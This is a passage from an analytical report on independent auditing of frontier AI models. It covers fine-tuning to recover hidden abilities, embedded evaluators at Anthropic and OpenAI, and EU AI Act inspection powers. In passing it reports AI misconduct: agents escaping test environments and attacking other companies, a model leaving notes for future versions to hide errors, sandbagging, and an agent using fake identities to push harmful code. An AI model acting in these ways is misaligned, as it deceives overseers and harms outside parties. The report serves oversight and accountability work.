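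The argument holds in a modest form, since black-box access is insufficient for some questions but access to the internals does not ensure a better audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is right to treat black-box access as the minimum. Even when a sparse autoencoder pointed AuditBench's agent towards AI regulation, the agent had to question the model to confirm the bias.

Casper and colleagues also conclude that auditors should say what access they had, and the later results make this more important. A report of no hidden objective is stronger evidence after three days with the training data than after a few days with a chat interface. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

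### Inspecting a model by changing it

Testing a model with prompts shows how it behaves now, but gives only a lower limit on how dangerous it could be made to be. If a developer has trained a model to suppress its knowledge of dangerous biology, an evaluator can try many prompts without eliciting that knowledge. It may still be there, and someone with a cleverer prompt may later find it.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that fine-tuning gives a more cautious estimate. They tested 65 models trained to suppress such knowledge, and on 64 fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt-based attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt-based attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

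All 65 models come from one small Llama model, and 64 are snapshots taken during training with just eight methods, which limits their variety. Stephen Casper co-wrote the study, so it is not an independent test of his earlier argument. But its result agrees with that of the sandbagging experiment, which used a larger model and a different way of hiding abilities.

An evaluator who only fine-tuned the five models that were exceptions in the Institute's test would have underestimated what a good prompt could get out of them. Someone who wants to know the worst a model can do should try both fine-tuning and prompting.

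Developers of open-weight models already had reason to test them by modifying the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Che and colleagues' result gives developers of closed models a reason to do the same. Even if customers can never change the weights, changing them during an evaluation helps show what future prompts might extract.

Some inspection therefore requires modification. If outsiders may look at a model but never alter it, they cannot use the method that most reliably recovered hidden abilities in these studies, or run steering experiments to test whether a feature causes a behaviour.

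Inspectors can do this kind of fine-tuning without a private copy of the weights. In the sandbagging experiment, they trained the model on no more than 16 examples per test, and one example was enough to restore full performance. A hosted fine-tuning service like OpenAI's could do this if it accepted examples that an ordinary filter might reject, such as correct answers to questions about dangerous biology.

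The altered model may be more dangerous than the original, because the test is meant to bring out abilities that the developer suppressed. The host should therefore delete the altered model when the evaluation ends.

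## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026

Outsiders need a developer's cooperation to run the most revealing tests on a closed model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside evaluators rarely saw a model's internals or training data. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to host embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with some of an employee's access.

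### Access before the pledges

Companies used to bring in outside testers when a model had finished training and was about to go on sale. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that people in the field considered this insufficient, because a model can start to misbehave during training or while the company is using it internally before release.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave their most capable internal models to METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, for evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this access, which included the models' raw written reasoning.

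After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. According to METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), the team mostly studied the week of 7 to 13 July. The investigation's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's internal investigation.

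Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that they worked on OpenAI devices, which never left the building.

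In September Anthropic pledged to bring in outside evaluators permanently, a step Dario Amodei proposed for AI laboratories in an essay. Anthropic said the evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how it builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same, giving evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies later signed a White House accord that also calls for independent assessment.

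"Employee-like" is a vague standard because employees of the same company have very different access. A recruiter at an AI company probably sees less of its models than METR saw in the spring. The promise is specific only if the company says which employees it means.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic named its outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees received access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They also got office space and company laptops. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

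Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations, and a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court.

Excluding model architecture (the number, size and arrangement of a model's layers) is more awkward for an evaluator. Competitors would like to know these details, but they can also affect how dangerous a model is. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in its activations and less in writing, a monitor that reads the written reasoning would miss more, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might trust the monitor too much. Reuters reports that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk has been a main sticking point in negotiations between evaluators and AI companies.

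METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | What evaluators receive | Who controls publication | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Access close to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

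SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped test gpt-oss, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage and carry more limited rights.

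### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR evaluate AI models, Transluce develops ways to examine them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table summarises them.

| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Access OpenAI describes | Length |
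|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and behaviour they flagged | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, and how to correct faults | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own software | Not given |
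| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | Not given |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, data on model behaviour, and documents arguing that models are safe | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |

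A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, like those Schreiber and Goldstein used to see when misalignment began.

Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

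To check the claim about training, Apollo can look at records of individual attempts during reinforcement learning. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, these include the rewards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 200 attempts at a programming task, admits them in half and hides them in the other half. If the attempts with hidden mistakes earned higher rewards on average, training was pushing the model towards concealment, whatever its developers intended. An outsider who could only question the finished model could not discover this. OpenAI has reported a similar case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

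It's harder to show that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempts, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about three in 10,000, which would still allow for about 300 attempts in a million sessions. If Apollo read only the sessions that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, it would learn little about what the monitors missed, so it would need a sample of the others too.

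METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Within that run, METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two provisionally agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but did not settle its scope.

Critics said all this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, 2026). According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.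 He also thinks each project is worthwhile and the assessors are well chosen.

OpenAI responds that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said that assessors are getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. That fairly describes Apollo's project, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because OpenAI has given assessors a set of assignments rather than the kind of access Altman promised.

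### Activations, fine-tuning and copies of the weights

Only Goodfire's announced work clearly involves a model's internals. Its researchers will use their software to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models, which almost certainly means reading activations.

OpenAI's general statement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, lists "model checkpoints" among the resources that assessors may receive. A checkpoint is a file of weights, so this could mean that outsiders get copies, but the details for each assessor suggest otherwise. Apollo can send queries to checkpoints and METR can sample answers from them, and neither activity requires access to the weights. The published details do not indicate that Apollo, METR or Transluce may read activations, and whether any of the four assessors may hold weight files has not been disclosed.

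OpenAI has also not made clear whether assessors may fine-tune its models. METR's assignment includes "elicitation experiments", which are attempts to bring out behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. These could involve fine-tuning or only prompting. Apollo will get the tools and computing power it needs for independent tests, but it is unclear whether those tests may include fine-tuning. Goodfire says it will help debug undesired behaviour, which it could do by altering a model or by telling OpenAI's staff what to alter.

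Neither Reuters nor UA.News reports whether the six METR staff at Anthropic may read activations, fine-tune models or hold weights. If some members of Anthropic's risk assessment teams may do the first two, METR's "roughly equal" access might include them. However, the ban on architectural details could interfere with reading activations, because the length of a list of activations reveals the model's width. Anthropic would have to hide the raw lists or make an exception.

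Judging by the auditing experiments, being unable to fine-tune a model would handicap evaluators more than being unable to read its activations. This matters most for Apollo, which studies models that work covertly against their developers, because such a model might deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI could let assessors start training jobs from the kind of supervised device that the METR and Redwood researchers used in the summer.

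### Publication and redactions

Control over publication was in dispute before either arrangement began. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

Under the final terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed similar principles for the whole industry, including publishing promptly and disclosing redactions and limits on access.

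Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI, one about what training rewarded and one about tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and what it could not assess.

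A right to remove evidence can weaken a report even if its conclusion stays in. Suppose Apollo concludes that training did reward concealment, and OpenAI has the examples removed because they would reveal how its training works. Readers would have to take Apollo's word, and OpenAI could dispute the finding without anyone being able to check. Apollo's right to explain the gap is therefore important, though it helps readers decide how much to trust the report more than it helps them test it.

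METR opens its account of the Hugging Face investigation by stating that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the account's conclusions. The *Frontier Risk Report* carries a similar statement about all four companies. Readers still rely on METR's judgement of what is important, but they know that someone who saw the missing material considered whether it was.

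The terms of the summer exercise were tighter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. A company has good reason to keep the details of a security test secret, since they could help an attacker, but it can still let its reviewers say that it removed something. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

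Two of the current arrangements allow less public disclosure than Apollo's. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Transluce, according to thezvi, cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders know least about. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but badly on an internal one, it could publish only the first finding.

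There is some evidence that METR will use its freedom to criticise. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI systems doing AI research, and finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The review covered a document Anthropic had already written, so publishing it was easier than disclosing an incident the company would rather keep quiet. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, includes reviews of two chapters of the August report, dated 20 October and 5 November.

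### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for and which official accounts are incomplete. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx told NPR. By her count, only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

Apollo may speak to employees OpenAI approves, and it can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

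Apollo also can't publish something it learned in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI's spokesperson said that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for getting statements about things they hear informally.

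The rule about confirmation is defensible because an employee may be misinformed or have a grievance, and a rumour in an official assessment could do unfair damage. The rule would also push Apollo to look for records, which are better evidence. The approved list is harder to justify. OpenAI already controls what Apollo can publish, so the list mainly adds control over what Apollo hears. An employee who isn't on the list cannot tell Apollo about a problem without the company finding out.

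That employee might also worry about her job. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, they were ostensibly fired for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from talking to assessors. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators during the investigation. He described Altman's promise as an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after what Altman had said. All three have an obvious reason to criticize OpenAI, but they also saw the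 negotiations or the earlier investigation firsthand.

Anthropic's policy is much more open, since it encourages staff to treat METR's team as colleagues. METR also wants developers to allow private interviews. Anthropic's encouragement doesn't guarantee privacy, and someone using a company laptop in a company office may assume the company can see who they've been talking to.

### Who chooses and pays

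Both companies choose their own evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often also approves the individual members of each team. The magazine has an interest in the matter because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses, but the terms it objects to also appear in the assessors' announcements.

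Outside evaluators see unreleased models and training code, so a company has good reasons to check who they are and to want some say in choosing them. It could still check them if an outside body picked the evaluators and let the company object to a particular person on security grounds. Bucknall and Trager suggested a similar arrangement for research access, in which an independent board would decide on applications.

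Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR has daily access, as those inspectors do. However, a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

Money is less of a problem for METR than for some of the other evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* says that it accepts no payment for its work with AI companies, although they have given it access to models and free use of them. In August, METR reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months. It still needs Anthropic's permission, however, and an evaluator that publishes something embarrassing might get less access next time, regardless of who funds it.

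Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture plainly does not meet. A critical report could endanger that business as well as the evaluation contract. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

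Goodfire's work at OpenAI resembles consulting more than auditing. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even so, a company that helps correct a model's faults is badly placed to judge afterwards whether the model is safe, because it would be assessing its own work. OpenAI could avoid this by having Goodfire find and fix problems and having another assessor check the result.

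### How much a small team can check

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs accepts that METR's access is a real step but doubts that six people can audit a company like Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that people with employee-level access get as many documents as an employee does, and that six of them would spend most of their time keeping up. He adds that large banks have whole teams of resident inspectors who rotate.

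The Hugging Face investigation supports his point. The three researchers had so much material that they delegated a large part of the analysis to AI agents, and they warned in their report that these agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Evaluators who use AI systems to look for misbehaviour by AI systems also have to consider whether their tools misbehave in the same way.

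Still, the new arrangements are much larger. Three people on site for six days amount to at most 18 person-days, while six Apollo researchers working for four months amount to about 500. OpenAI's narrow scopes also have an advantage, since a small team can study one subject properly. Six people with access to everything would have to choose what to leave out, and they should publish that choice with their findings.

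### The gap between insiders and outsiders

The dispute over OpenAI's programme is about what embedded evaluators are for. OpenAI starts each engagement by agreeing on a scope, then provides the access that scope requires. This works well for testing claims already stated, such as Apollo's four, and it limits how many secrets each outsider learns.

Access by request works badly for finding problems that nobody has thought of, because an outsider can't request a document she doesn't know exists. An employee might come across it while looking for something else, or hear about it from a colleague. Korbak makes this distinction in saying that auditors need the access of an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". METR similarly said in October that evaluators studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar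 questions.

Outsiders also need insiders' records to interpret results that anyone can obtain. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. The model may be willing to accept a shutdown, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that test. Its answers look the same either way, and only someone who can see the training data can tell which is true. Fangcun had no such data when it ran its shutdown tests on DeepSeek's model.

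Apollo wants an employee's level of access, including data and records that are unfavourable to the developer. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but it may withhold information on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. The intellectual property exception is broad because it covers nearly everything about how a company trains its models. An assessor who hasn't seen a document also can't tell whether the company had a good reason to withhold it. Apollo accepted these terms as a first step and got permission to describe the limits publicly.

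The strongest reason to give outside evaluators less access than employees is the risk of leaks. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors need not be riskier than employees, but this is less convincing for an organisation like METR, which works with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. A secret could pass between the two companies without anyone changing jobs. Assigning different people to each company would reduce this risk, but colleagues could still share information.

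Attackers also target outside organisations. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An intrusion could have been far more serious if METR had kept a developer's weights on its own servers, which is a good argument against giving evaluators copies.

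The risk of a breach at an outside evaluator is a much weaker argument against letting evaluators read training records or run experiments on the developer's own machines than against giving them copies of the weights. An intruder in METR's network would not reach what METR's staff can see only on an Anthropic laptop, unless the staff had copied it into their notes. Anthropic has accepted that risk for six people. OpenAI has the same kind of secrets to protect but gives its assessors less access, and it has not explained why its risk would be greater.

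## Who has a legal right to inspect: the EU AI Act and American rules

METR can work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect a model whether or not the developer agrees. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, and by late November there were no reports that the Commission had used it.

### Article 92

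The Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and puts extra duties on the developers of the most capable ones, which it treats as a "systemic risk". Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, may evaluate a model on two grounds. It may check whether a developer is obeying the Act if the information it requested from the developer is not enough to tell. It may also investigate a systemic risk to the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before either kind of evaluation, and it has no standing right to test every new model before release.

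Article 92 is vague about technical access, mentioning APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. It lets the Commission demand the weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is using it. The Commission may ask for all the access the developer's employees have, and more. The developer must not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the evaluation.

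Inspecting and modifying the system's state almost certainly includes reading and altering activations. The regulation does not mention fine-tuning, but its list is not exhaustive, and inspectors with access to the weights and the hosting computers could fine-tune the model. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a question about copyright would rarely justify a demand for the weights.

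The regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" means receiving a copy of the weights or only using them on the developer's machines. The Commission has to set the conditions each time it makes a request. It would have good reason not to ask for a copy, since one stored on a government or university server would give thieves another target.

The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logs of the inspectors' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could see the test questions in the logs might train its next model to pass them. But a host also uses logs to notice when someone is reconstructing the weights or using an unguarded model to plan an attack. Without them, the developer has to trust the Commission to supervise its own inspectors.

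### Who does the inspecting

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them from a list drawn up after an open call, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through ordinary public procurement. The developer may object in writing, and the Commission may dismiss an expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the person does not meet the criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, chose their own embedded evaluators.

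When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, including developers other than the one under inspection. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI would count, and METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic presumably would too, although METR takes no payment. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts with such contracts. The Commission would lose some of the most experienced evaluators if it excluded them, but any it appointed would be inspecting companies whose goodwill they need for future work.

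Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain adequate security. The regulation has no provision on whether they may publish their findings, so the public could learn less from an Article 92 evaluation than from METR's reports.

### The penalty for refusing

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

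Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A large developer might worry more about losing European customers than about a fine. The Commission says it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases it can block a model from the market on first evidence of a breach, before formal proceedings begin.

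### What the Commission has done since August

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in late August that the Commission had just used its enforcement powers for the first time, to request information from AI developers. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests asked about security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models already on the market. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

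On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed.

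Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information. She said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

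Her last remark is a good argument for using Article 92, because a company that does not know what its agents did cannot explain it in a written answer. Someone would have to examine the model and the systems it ran on. If the answers to the November questions are inadequate, the Commission could also argue that it has met the first ground for an evaluation.

The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and says it may use its formal powers if these are not enough. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check.

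The Commission could face a legal challenge if it goes further. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in this case.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also inspect a provider's premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system (as opposed to a model), if the system's provider also made the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model would presumably qualify. OpenAI, by comparison, lets Apollo interview only employees OpenAI has approved.

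### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Most outside testing under the Act will probably happen without Article 92. Developers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. Under the Code, developers bring in the outside evaluators themselves and promise them "appropriate" access.

Charnock and colleagues set out what this involves:

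- For most serious risks, evaluators should have at least 20 business days, or four working weeks.
- Where it is relevant to the risk, they should receive the system prompt, the training data, the test sets, past results and the document describing how the developer wants the model to behave.
- They should be able to test whether safeguards survive deliberate attacks.
- After release, outside evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, along with its written reasoning.

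The Code does not say exactly what "appropriate" means. It may be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Best practice depends on what developers generally accept, so companies influence their own standard. If they all offered only a chat interface, that might become best practice. DeepSeek's release tiers have a similar weakness because they depend on what its competitors have published.

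It was also unclear in mid-2026 who would qualify as an evaluator. In June the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and well qualified the Code's outside evaluators should be.

AEF-1 is a separate standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Charnock and colleagues describe it as a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for enough technical access to assess the characteristic being tested, which is sensible but leaves room for disagreement about how much is enough. It also says evaluators should be told about the training process, the developer's own results and any known vulnerabilities, where relevant. The Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users can fine-tune the model.

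That recommendation is too narrow. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss, and this applies whether or not users can fine-tune the model. OpenAI's decision to close its fine-tuning service makes this more important, because that service was the one case in which the recommendation would clearly have applied to its models.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make "appropriate" more precise by proposing three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

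| Level | Access to the model | Main information | Time | Standard in the Code, in the researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers; copies from partway through training; a version without refusal training; written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; topics left out of the training data; statements about internal test results; performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
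| AL2 | Fine-tuning on any data; probabilities of words; responses of the safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests; settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own measure of success; full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

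The last column is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. The Code contains no such levels, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently. They also relied on public information about what companies were providing, which may be incomplete.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could break into a well-defended network, and the model does badly on her tests. At AL1, she can switch off the filters, use a version that doesn't refuse, and read its reasoning. If the model still fails, it may lack the ability, or it may be hiding the ability by imitating a weaker model, as the sandbagging models did in Taylor and colleagues' experiment.

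At AL2, she can fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions. A sudden jump in its score would be evidence, but not proof, that the model already had the ability. She can also read the probability the model assigns to a dangerous answer it would rarely give. At AL3, she can look for signs of deception in the model's activations and read Anthropic's full test reports to see whether it scored higher in those tests.

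Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a larger one or when the release decision depends on the result. Anthropic limits Mythos 5.1 to approved organisations because people could misuse its cybersecurity and biology skills, so AL1 looks too weak for it. The researchers think developers could already offer AL2 without significant security risks.

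In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access to a closed model. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI, announced in November, probably changed that. If other companies follow, reading activations could become part of the state of the art, and the Code's signatories would find it harder to refuse.

The Commission already has the power to demand everything in the table. An evaluator under the Code might get only AL1, even when studying the same model for the same risk.

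### Open-weight models

Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, read its activations and fine-tune it, as an evaluator with AL3 access could. But the download does not include the other information available at AL3, such as the developer's internal test reports or a breakdown of the training data. A regulator's power to demand information is therefore still useful after the weights are public.

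The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk, but Article 92 has no exception for open weights. Under the Code, publishing the weights is one acceptable way to give outside evaluators access after release. This meets researchers' need for access but also gives everyone else the same access.

The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but this would not recall the copies already downloaded.

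### American rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The act gives officials and the public a right to documents, but it does not entitle anyone to query an unreleased model, read its activations or fine-tune it.

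A requirement to hire an auditor can go further, but an auditor may be able to satisfy it by checking only whether a company followed its own written procedures, which would not reveal an objective hidden in the model. The main thing to check in the Illinois and California audit laws, and in the pending FRONTIER Act, is whether such a review would be enough. Unless a law specifies access to a model's internals, as the EU regulation does, the company and its auditor will probably decide what the auditor sees.

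The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for independent assessment, but it is voluntary, so it gives an evaluator no right to see documents or internals if a signatory refuses. The accord may still put pressure on companies, since breaking a public promise is embarrassing. But OpenAI's dispute over "employee-like access" shows how much a company can narrow a promise when it writes the contracts.

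American authorities can also seek information after something has gone wrong. Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating the recent incidents. Such investigations can uncover what a company knew, but they come too late to test a model before release.

### Britain and Claude Mythos 5.1

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has more experience testing leading models than most regulators, but it depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic had refused to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern inside the institute and the government. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

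AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, with internet access and without Anthropic's cyber safeguards. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions that AISI recorded across 122 runs. In one case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

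This may explain the refusal, though neither side has confirmed a reason. Ticong points out that the restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations does not fully explain it, because AISI tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. If Anthropic was worried about a repeat, it could have offered a test without internet access. AISI may have received the model later, but by then it had missed the period when its findings could most easily have changed the safeguards.

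AISI had no access before release, which is below AL1 in Charnock and colleagues' scheme. Anthropic says that a year earlier, government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. Anthropic was able to withdraw that level of cooperation for one model without breaking any law.

The European Commission would have had a stronger case, though perhaps not a sufficient one. It would have needed one of the two grounds in Article 92. Anthropic could also have argued that a model available only to American organisations was not on the European market. The Commission might have replied that Claude Fable 5.1, the generally available version, is the same underlying model.

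### Researchers whom no developer has chosen

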